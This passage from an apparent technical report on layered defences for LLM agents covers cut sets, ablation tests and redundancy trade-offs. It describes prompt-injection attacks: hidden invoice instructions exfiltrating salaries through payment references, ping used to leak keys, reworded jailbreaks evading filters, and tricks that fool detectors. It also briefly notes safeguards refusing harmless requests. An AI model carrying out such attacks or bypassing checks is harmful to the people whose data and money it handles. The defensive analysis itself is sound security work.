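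Ghassabani and colleagues also developed a faster method, which reuses information from the original proof. On a benchmark of 476 models, it added an average of 17% to the proof time with the fastest of four solvers. Its cores included unnecessary parts and were on average 21% larger than minimal ones. Removing parts one at a time reached its one-hour limit on 19 models. The researchers proved that checking whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking.

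### Three altimeters that did not back each other up

Larraz, Laurent and Tinelli, in *Merit and Blame Assignment with Kind 2*, describe a model checker that can find all the minimal cores. It sorts parts by whether they appear in every core, some cores or none. They label the parts in every core MUST, and these are the load-bearing parts. The tool can also list the minimal cut sets.

One example is an aircraft that must stay below a certain altitude. It has three altimeters in case one fails, and a voting component averages the two readings closest to each other. The controller points the nose down when this average gets near the limit. Kind 2 proved that the aircraft would stay below the limit, but it also put all three altimeters in the MUST group. The proof depended on every altimeter being accurate, so having three gave no protection if one failed.

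The safety margin was too small because the controller had allowed for an error of only 10 metres. Suppose the aircraft is at 1,000 metres and a working altimeter can be wrong by up to 10 metres. Two working altimeters might read 990 and 1,010 while the broken one reads 971. The closest two readings are 971 and 990, so the average is 980.5, nearly 20 metres too low.

Doubling that allowance fixed the problem. The new minimal cut sets included each pair of altimeters but no single altimeter. Six other parts remained load-bearing, including the controller's rule for lowering the nose and several assumptions about how the aircraft moves. The original design had a valid safety proof, and a diagram of it would have shown three altimeters and a vote, but neither would have revealed that the altimeters did not back each other up.

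Real systems can have far more cut sets than anyone could read. The NASA contractor report lists the cut sets for one safety property in a model of an aircraft's wheel brakes: eight single parts, 3,665 pairs and 883,981 sets of four. The computer ran out of memory while searching for sets of five. Engineers usually discard combinations that are unlikely enough, which here left only the single parts and the pairs.

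The report's cut-set analysis did not yet handle faults that depend on each other, so an auditor should look for shared causes before discarding large cut sets.

### Switching parts off

An auditor derives cut sets from a description of the system, and that description may be wrong. Researchers test such descriptions by ablation, which means removing a part to see what changes. In a security test, the part should fail in a way that makes the system less safe. To remove the secrecy labels, for example, the auditor could mark every file as Public. Deleting the labels might instead make the gate block everything, which would look like good security.

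If the auditor attacks the office agent's payroll machine with different parts switched off, the results should be as follows.

| Switched off | Do secrets stay in? | Are payments safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The allowlist | Yes | Yes |
| The gate | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

Removing just the gate or just the allowlist does not cause a leak. An auditor who removed one part at a time would conclude that both were useless for secrecy. If the company then removed both to save money, its secrets could leak. An ablation therefore has to include pairs of parts, and should also test each layer with all the others switched off.

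Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five parts can be on or off in 32 ways and 20 parts in more than a million. The auditor can instead test only the minimal cut sets and minimal sufficient sets. For each cut set, the auditor switches off just those parts and checks that an attack can now succeed. For each sufficient set, the auditor leaves only those parts on and checks that attacks still fail. This takes five tests for secrecy and four for payments.

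If the lists are correct, these tests also settle every other combination, because each one either breaks a whole cut set or leaves a sufficient set intact. Mittal and Thakkar found that, in artificial problems with up to 80 assumptions, their program needed exactly this number of queries whenever the attacks it received had minimal lists of assumptions that would stop them.

A successful attack proves that the remaining parts are not enough, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that they are, especially in a small test. If 24 attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence.

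### SecureClaw's two mechanisms

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran an ablation of this kind on a defence with two main mechanisms. When an agent reads sensitive data, a gateway stores the original and gives the agent only a reference ID and a short summary. When the agent requests an action, a separate program called the executor checks that the policy has approved that exact request. Only the executor can send emails or make payments, and it fetches the stored data when it does so. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor rejects the request.

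The ablation ran the same 24 attacks on each version of a multi-agent system and measured whether secrets leaked inside it, through messages between agents or through their shared memory.

| Version | Leaks in messages | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both mechanisms | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without the executor's check | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without reference IDs | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Without either | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

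Reference IDs clearly matter for these leaks. The executor's check made no detectable difference, with or without the IDs. The last two rows differ by one leak, which could easily be chance. This rules out the possibility that the IDs were masking a benefit from the check, at least for leaks as common as those in the test.

The executor is meant to support another claim, that nobody can carry out an unauthorised action. Ma and Schmid tested it with 29 requests, assuming an attacker had complete control of the agent. The executor refused all 25 malicious requests, which included altered and reused approvals, and accepted the four legitimate ones. This is direct evidence that the check works, although the tests were not an ablation.

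A larger comparison also suggests that stopping harmful actions and stopping leaks depend on different mechanisms. Faramesh, a defence that controls only actions, reduced the attack success rate from about 92% to zero on a benchmark of agent actions. In 496 leakage tests, leaks occurred in 94% of cases both with Faramesh and with no defence, compared with 3% with SecureClaw.

The two mechanisms protect different things, but they share a gateway. The gateway that creates the reference IDs also prepares each request for approval and adds the caller's identity. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that SecureClaw's protection fails if the gateway is compromised. The gateway is therefore part of a core that both mechanisms depend on. The ablation could not reveal this because every version tested either kept the gateway or removed only one of its functions.

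### A ladder of eight versions

An auditor can also measure mechanisms by adding them one at a time. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) compared eight versions of a system in which one component proposes an action, another approves it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the records. The benchmark had 313 cases, and the main measure covered 117 attempts to get a forbidden command past the rules by disguising it, for instance with an unusual file path.

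| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% |
| Rules that check the command's text | 43.6% |
| Full set of roles and checks | 30.8% |
| The same, with a check that the approved file has not changed | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

(The other three versions either accepted different kinds of input or are not useful for this comparison.)

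Only the last two steps add a single mechanism each, so only they show what one mechanism does. The file check looks worthless in this table because it was designed for a different attack, in which the agent gets a harmless file approved and then swaps its contents. Against attacks that changed something after approval, the check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, had no effect on those attacks.

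A ladder also favours the mechanisms added earlier. The sandbox was added last, so it could get credit only for the 36 attacks that every earlier mechanism had missed, and it stopped 27 of them. Some of the attacks credited to the rules might have failed against the sandbox too. Testing the sandbox without the rules would show how many of those attacks it also stops.

The main results came from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. The model had predicted that five would succeed. Five did, but they were different attacks from the five predicted. One of the successful attacks deleted a file outside the permitted folder. The model had assumed that a sandbox that refuses to change a file would also refuse to delete it, but the real sandbox allowed deletions on a different disk volume. An auditor who compared only the totals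 would have concluded that the model was accurate.

Jing also removed the real sandbox and repeated the test. Of 88 attacks that gave a valid comparison, 45 succeeded only without the sandbox, and none succeeded only with it. This test measures the sandbox's contribution better than the ladder does, because it used the real software and changed nothing else. But ablation can be dangerous. In an early attempt, two attacks escaped through a network share and deleted a protected file from the live system. Jing restored the file and excluded such attacks from then on.

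Running the tests uncovered four software faults that design reviews had missed. One made certain requests always fail with an error, which the system counted as a refusal, making it look stricter and therefore safer. Another let an agent use the same approval repeatedly, which Jing found only by replaying an old one.

### A rate limit that looked like a filter

Test conditions can also make a mechanism look like a backup when it isn't. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used four simple programs that imitated a chatbot service to test which kinds of defence stop which threats. The first had no defences. The second refused prompts that contained known attack phrases. The third capped the length of answers, permitted only one model and accepted at most five requests per second. The fourth had all of these defences, and it also required a login to see the list of tools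 and removed passwords and personal data from text.

An automated scanner sent each target 17 kinds of attack and counted the vulnerabilities it found.

| Threat | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaked system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
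| Excessive use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, the phrase filter and the usage limits each stop jailbreaks alone, but the usage limits did so because the scanner sent its attacks fast enough to exceed the limit. The target then rejected later requests whatever they contained. In a separate test, Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, and the target with only usage limits blocked none of them. An attacker could do the same, so the usage limits are not a reliable backup for the phrase filter.

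In the slower test, the phrase filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreak prompts but only 5% after a language model reworded them. The zeros in its column apply only to the specific prompts the scanner used.

Maiorano also put a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the filter. The share of blocked prompts did not change, but the model's own safety training may have produced refusals that the test missed, because a reply counted as blocked only if it contained a standard refusal phrase or an error code. Maiorano didn't test the model without the filter, and says that this would be necessary to measure what the model contributes. Maiorano also notes that adding one kind of defence at a time cannot show how defences interact.

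### What the diagram leaves out

A fault tree can include only the parts somebody thought to list. It shows the office agent's gate and firewall as separate parts, but things nobody listed may connect them.

| Shared factor | What the auditor should ask |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Could one file, setting or update switch off both? |
| Credentials | Could one account or password change both? |
| Vendors | Do both depend on the same supplier, cloud service or software library? |
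| Maintainers | Does the same person or team build and review both? |
| Label sources | Where do the labels come from, and could one mistake corrupt several kinds? |

Suppose one administrator account can change both the gate and the firewall. The auditor should add the account to the tree as a separate part, A. An attacker who steals its password can let secrets out, so {A} is a minimal cut set for secrecy. If the password has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the risk to secrecy rises from about 0.03% to 0.13%, and most of it now comes from the account. Giving the firewall a separate administrator would remove this cut set. The beta factor, described earlier, roughly allows for shared causes that nobody has identified.

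Shared label sources need the same treatment. If one component attaches both the secrecy and integrity labels, its failure immediately defeats payment safety and leaves only the allowlist to protect secrets. SecureClaw's guarantees also depend on the gateway recognising which data is sensitive. Ma and Schmid warn that the guarantees no longer apply if the gateway misclassifies a field or an agent can reach a tool that bypasses the checks.

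Approvals can also be less separate than they look. Jing cites an industry warning that separation of duties can break down among AI agents, because an agent can get its own request approved by routing it through another agent. Several precautions in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations shared a hidden dependence on configuration.

An auditor should also look for routes missing from the tree. The analysis of the payroll machine assumed that a payment order could not carry a secret, but bank transfers usually include a reference that the recipient can read. If hidden text in an invoice takes control of the agent and the gate fails, the agent could send a stranger one cent with somebody's salary in the reference. The allowlist would not stop this, because the payment system is a permitted destination.

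The cut sets for secrecy are now {M}, {C}, {I} and {S, N}, so the gate and its comparison are load-bearing again, and the integrity labels have become load-bearing for secrecy too. If somebody marks the malicious invoice as Trusted, the gate will allow the payment, because the payment system may hold private data. The company could largely restore its second layer by having the payment system write the reference itself, although an attacker might still encode a little information in the amounts.

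### What the audit report should state

For each claim, the auditor's report should give the exact wording, the sets of parts that suffice to uphold it, and the minimal cut sets. It should name every load-bearing part and say which failures each backup survives. Assumptions, including any shared accounts, suppliers or label sources, should appear next to the claim that depends on them.

The test results should give the number of attempts and successes, the software version, and whether the attackers could adapt. The report should also list any cut set or sufficient set that nobody has tested on the real system. Where two layers back each other up, it should give the joint miss rate from a test of the assembled stack. Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers can help interpret that rate.

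After the company has separated the administrator accounts and changed how it writes payment references, the core of the report on the payroll machine might look like this.

| | Secrecy | Payment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | No secret data reaches anyone outside the company | Untrusted text cannot trigger a payment |
| Parts that suffice | The gate, comparison and secrecy labels; or the allowlist | The gate, comparison and integrity labels |
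| Load-bearing parts | None of the five listed | The gate, the comparison and the integrity labels |
| Backup | The allowlist, if the gate or its labels fail | None |
| Main assumptions | Different accounts control the gate and the firewall; the agent cannot write payment references; amounts reveal too little to matter | The employee's own request contains no hidden instructions |
| Essential tests | Attack with only the allowlist working, then with only the gate working | Attack with each of the three parts switched off in turn, then with only those three working |
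| When to repeat the audit | After any change to the gate, the labels, the allowlist or the payment system | After any change to the gate, the labels or the tools that can make payments |

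## When is it better to strengthen one mechanism than to add another?

The audit of the payroll machine found that payment safety depends on the gate, the comparison and the integrity labels, none of which has a backup. The company could make these mechanisms more reliable or add another behind them. The better choice depends largely on whether anyone can verify the existing mechanisms and on what a new one would share with them.

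### The case for a small mechanism

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends keeping protection mechanisms as simple and small as possible, a principle it calls economy of mechanism. Most software faults show up in normal use because something stops working. A fault that allows unauthorised access can stay hidden for years, because ordinary users never attempt that access. Somebody has to read the code line by line to find it, which is practical only if there isn't much code.

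Some theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, apply this principle. As Littlewood and Rushby explain, the search may be huge and complicated, but every step must pass through a small kernel that applies a few basic rules. If the kernel is sound, a bug in the search can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved it sound.

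Saltzer and Schroeder's advice limits the size of each mechanism more than the number, so a system can follow economy of mechanism and still have several safeguards. They also recommended mechanisms that need two keys to unlock them, and advised designers to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.

### One explicit assumption

Cryptographers often rest a security proof on one assumption. They show that anyone who could break an encryption scheme could also solve a particular mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers. The scheme is then secure as long as that problem is hard. The assumption is load-bearing, but it is public, so anyone can try to refute it.

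In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that provable defences generally work this way. In a secure computer system, the equivalent assumption is that an attacker cannot tamper with the trusted base. They find it unclear what the assumption could be for AI agents, because the language model is often part of the trusted base and nobody can prove that it will always enforce a rule.

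Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. Defences can rely on the bit because it always works. A check that works 99% of the time is much weaker than it sounds because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a check.

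This conclusion is most convincing for claims about the model's own judgement. For narrower claims, systems such as FIDES do have explicit assumptions, including that the labels are correct and that every action passes through the checker, and engineers can examine both. But somebody still has to decide what the agent may do, which changes with each request.

In two of the paper's eleven case studies, developers could repair the existing mechanism. Amp, a coding agent, could edit its own settings file, so hidden instructions could make it add malicious commands to the list it ran automatically. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but by mistake it did not ask before running "ping", a network tool. An attacker could use ping to send out secret keys as part of a website address. Locking the settings file and restricting where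 ping can connect would fix these faults directly. The faults violate two of the 1972 requirements for a reference monitor, that nobody can tamper with it and that it covers every access.

### A simple safeguard behind a complex one

If a safeguard is too complex to verify, a defender may still be able to verify a simple one behind it. Littlewood and Rushby studied this arrangement because of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so its target was to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an engineer might reasonably argue that its design has no faults.

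They call a channel, meaning one of the two systems, "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it operates. They ignore hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, because B acts whenever A does not.
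2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A fails.
3. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. If we already know p_A, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand, so we can multiply the two probabilities.

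This gives

probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplication was wrong for two email filters because an email that gets past one is more likely to be difficult, and so more likely to get past the other. Here, a difficult demand makes A more likely to fail but cannot put a fault into B. The bound does not require the channels to fail independently, since step 2 allows an imperfect B to fail on every demand that defeats A.

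If p_A and p_B are both one in a thousand, the bound is one in a million. By comparison, two complex channels that each fail once in a thousand demands, with a phi of 0.1, would fail together about once in 10,000. The one-in-a-million figure combines a 99.9% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails with a 0.1% chance that B is imperfect and the system may fail as often as A alone.

The office agent could use a similar arrangement. Suppose an LLM judge misses 10% of fraudulent payments to strangers, and a small program behind it refuses any payment to an account that is not on a fixed list. If the program has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that a fraudulent payment to a stranger gets past both is at most 0.1%.

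An attacker who learns to fool the judge every time can raise the bound to 1% but no higher, because no message can put a fault into a perfect program. That 1% is the chance that the program has any fault, not the share of attacks that succeed. If there is a fault, an attacker who finds it may succeed repeatedly.

### When doubts about the two channels are linked

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. An assessor has to estimate them, and a reason to doubt one channel may also be a reason to doubt the other. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the company managed both projects well, in which case each probability is 0.05%. If it did not, each is 0.55%. Both probabilities average 0.1%, but the average of their product is

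0.9 × 0.0005² + 0.1 × 0.0055² = 0.00000325,

or 3.25 in a million instead of one. The calculation is the same as for the cunning emails, but here the link is in the assessor's uncertainty rather than in the difficulty of the demands.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links should come only from faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system must do. They suggest that the assessor put all these doubts into one number, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if there is a shared fault. The bound becomes

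C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates of the two probabilities if there is no shared fault. With C at one in 100,000 and the others at one in a thousand, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000. Shared faults account for about ten elevenths of this. Making both channels ten times better would reduce the total only to about 1.0 in 100,000.

The method works only if C is large enough to cover every link, including less obvious ones such as poor management. British assessors commonly reject any claim that a system's chance of failure is below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby see these limits as a safeguard against setting C too low. If both channels run on the same type of computer and operating system, C should also account for doubts about that platform.

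The claim that B is probably perfect needs strong evidence too. They think thorough mathematical verification could reduce the probability of imperfection to about one in a thousand. Most of the remaining doubt would be about whether the formal specification says what the engineers meant, and whether the running program matches the verified design. A single failure in final testing would refute the claim, and the developers would have to replace the whole channel. A language model could serve as A, but current models are far too complex to serve as B.

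### How an extra safeguard can do harm

Either channel at Sizewell B can also shut down the reactor when nothing is wrong, so a second channel can add false alarms. A simple channel has the advantage that it adds none if it is also free of the faults that cause them. Adding AI safeguards can be much more disruptive, as Vicuna's seven-layer stack showed when it refused harmless requests.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, described other drawbacks of redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

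One reason is that an extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with aircraft engines. A second engine protects against the first one stopping, but either engine could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Let p be the probability that an engine stops during a flight, and q the probability that it causes a fatal fire. If the aircraft can fly on any one engine and the engines stop independently, the probability of losing an aircraft with n engines is approximately

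pⁿ + nq.

The table uses invented figures, with p at one in a thousand and q at two in a million.

| Engines | Losses per million flights because all engines stop | Losses per million flights from fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | Almost 0 | 8 | 8 |

The second engine makes the aircraft much safer, but the third and fourth make it slightly more dangerous because each one could catch fire. Adding guards carries a similar risk, since a recruit could secretly work for the attackers. An AI safeguard can also add risk if it needs access of its own. If the company sends the agent's files to an outside supplier's LLM judge for approval, secrets could leak from the supplier.

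An added safety feature caused an accident at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. In 1959, designers added zirconium liners below the core as a precaution against a severe accident. According to Touran (2022), one broke off and blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted in October 1966. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* adds that the liners were not necessary for their intended purpose.

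Sagan's second concern was that people may make less effort when they expect others to do the job. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would lower it by a fixed proportion. The table shows how often the whole force would stop an attack under each assumption, if one successful guard is enough to stop it.

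| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are either useless or almost unbeatable, depending on which curve is assumed. Bunn points out that no public data show which curve is right, and that larger forces have other advantages. Guards are more likely to fight, rather than run away, if they expect to win. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one insider to do damage. Bunn recommends collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already carry out. He also notes that Sagan's warning was not a recommendation against hiring more guards.

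Sagan's third concern was that managers who feel safer may take more risks. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and the company responds by letting the office agent make three times as many payments. The company should expect 50% more fraudulent payments than before.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated three effects of adding guards: infiltration by insiders, reduced effort and greater risk-taking. Only infiltration made security fall again by itself after an initial improvement. Reduced effort made infiltration worse, and greater risk-taking left the system more exposed to it. Security reached its target when managers improved their supervision of guards as the force grew.

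The simulation depends on assumed numbers, including how much less effort guards make when there are more of them than necessary. If the force is 20% larger than necessary, each guard is assumed to be only 70% as effective, so the force's total strength falls by 16%. Doubling the force raises its strength by only 10%. The simulated managers avoided a lasting decline because they kept hiring until security recovered, but a company that could afford only a few extra guards would have been worse off.

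### Strong attackers and small budgets

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), a forum post, applies similar doubts to AI safety. An intelligent attacker can probe each layer for its weakest point. A sufficiently capable one may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one highly secure layer would be better. This matters for AI because the attacker could be a government or an AI system more capable than people. However, the argument assumes that the defender can build such a layer.

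OscarD also points out that a small budget may achieve more if the defender spends it all on one defence. A lone researcher who divides the week between five defences may not make any of them work. Extra layers also make the system harder to understand, so its designers are more likely to make a mistake when arguing that it is safe. For a highly capable AI, OscarD would prefer one strong, easily checked argument to several vaguer ones.

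A commenter objected that safety engineers add barriers because even one that looks excellent may fail, not as a substitute for good ones. OscarD replied that resources are limited, so money for a new layer may have to come from an existing one. Both are right, depending on whether the new layer takes resources from the others. A company faces this trade-off if it moves its only security engineer from the gate to a new monitor, but not if it adds a cheap backup without weakening the gate.

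AI safeguards can also interfere with one another. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that removes suspicious instructions from a text, including safety instructions that a later safeguard needs. The paper also warns that frequent approval requests tire users, so an extra approval step for harmless actions could make them less careful about dangerous ones.

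A new layer may be vulnerable to the attack it is supposed to detect. One type of detector prompts a second language model to repeat a secret key while it reads a suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it is probably following instructions in the text instead. But the model receives the key and the text together. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an attacker can write instructions that make the model return the key and still carry out the attack.

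### Why defenders still add layers

Despite these problems, Kim, Liu and colleagues conclude that agents need several complementary defences because no single approach is enough. Christodorescu and colleagues agree that hardening one component is rarely sufficient. Even the no-execute bit does not stop an attacker from misusing code that is already in memory. Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment methods also supports using several defences, since every method they examined could fail in at least one way. OscarD concedes that strong safety arguments are hard to find, and that an argument for a very low risk may contain an unnoticed mistake.

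But many agents don't yet have the strong mechanism that extra layers are supposed to support. Kim, Liu and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found that all had monitoring and at least partial output checks, but none used information-flow control or formal verification. For these agents, building a gate that tracks labels would both strengthen the central mechanism and add a new kind of layer.

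Littlewood and Rushby stress that a second layer may still help considerably when its failures are correlated with those of the first. Suppose a company has a filter that misses 10% of attacks and can either improve it or add a second filter that also misses 10%. If it adds the second filter, the formula for joint misses gives a miss rate of 1% plus 9% times phi, where phi is the correlation between the two filters' misses.

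| If the company can improve the first filter to a miss rate of | A second filter is better if phi is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.44 |
| 3% | 0.22 |
| 2% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0 |

Yang's median phi for two LLM judges is 0.43. At that correlation, adding a second judge would help about as much as halving the first one's miss rate. The median for a judge and fixed rules is near zero, so adding rules with the same miss rate as the judge would cut the combined miss rate from 10% to about 1.1%. These comparisons hold only for a fixed mix of attacks, not for attackers who adapt.

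Layers can also give defenders more time to respond. OscarD compares them to military outposts, which may not stop an invading army but can delay it and warn the main force. Delay and warning are especially useful against an attacker that needs many attempts, like the automated one Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4.5. A monitor that detected the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out could keep the success rate close to that of a single attempt, even if it never blocked an attack directly.

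This works only if somebody responds, as with the fences at a nuclear site, and if there is still time to prevent the harm. A company may be able to recall a payment that the bank has not yet processed, but not a salary file that a stranger has already read.

### A decision rule

Before adding a layer, a company should look for anything that could defeat both the new layer and the existing one, such as a shared label source or administrator account. If it finds one, it should strengthen or separate that shared part first. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, this reduces C, which improving the individual channels cannot do. In an auditor's terms, it removes a cut set with only one member.

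If the existing mechanism is small enough to verify, the next step is to verify it and close any routes around it. If it is too complex or unpredictable to verify, the best addition is usually a simple check that works differently and can only block actions. The table lists the facts that should affect the decision.

| Question about the system | Strengthen the existing mechanism if | Add another if |
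|---|---|---|
| Can anyone verify the mechanism? | It is small, and its rules are precise | It is a language model or another complex program |
| What would the new layer share with it? | The same labels, platform or blind spots | Very little, and tests show few joint misses |
| What would more work on the mechanism achieve? | A large reduction in its miss rate | Only a small improvement |
| Can attackers try repeatedly? | Yes, and nobody would notice or respond | Yes, but the new layer would raise an alarm in time |
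| What side effects would the new layer have? | It needs access to secrets, interferes with other safeguards or blocks too much useful work | It needs little access and rarely blocks useful work |
| How will people react? | They will check less carefully or give the agent more power | Their duties and the agent's powers will stay the same |

A company may need to strengthen one mechanism and add another. On the payroll machine, the label comparison is one line of code, so the company should verify it. It should also check that every route out passes through the gate. The integrity labels are harder to verify because they depend on judgements about which sources to trust, so they need a backup. A second language model that reads the same invoices may not be a good backup, because it could fall for the same hidden instructions.

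A better backup would be a list of approved accounts that the bank keeps and the agent cannot change. The bank's check would not run on the company's computers or use its labels, and it could be simple enough to verify. It would stop payments to unlisted accounts even if the gate failed. But a malicious invoice could still trigger a payment to a supplier on the list, so the gate, the comparison and the integrity labels would remain load-bearing for those payments.
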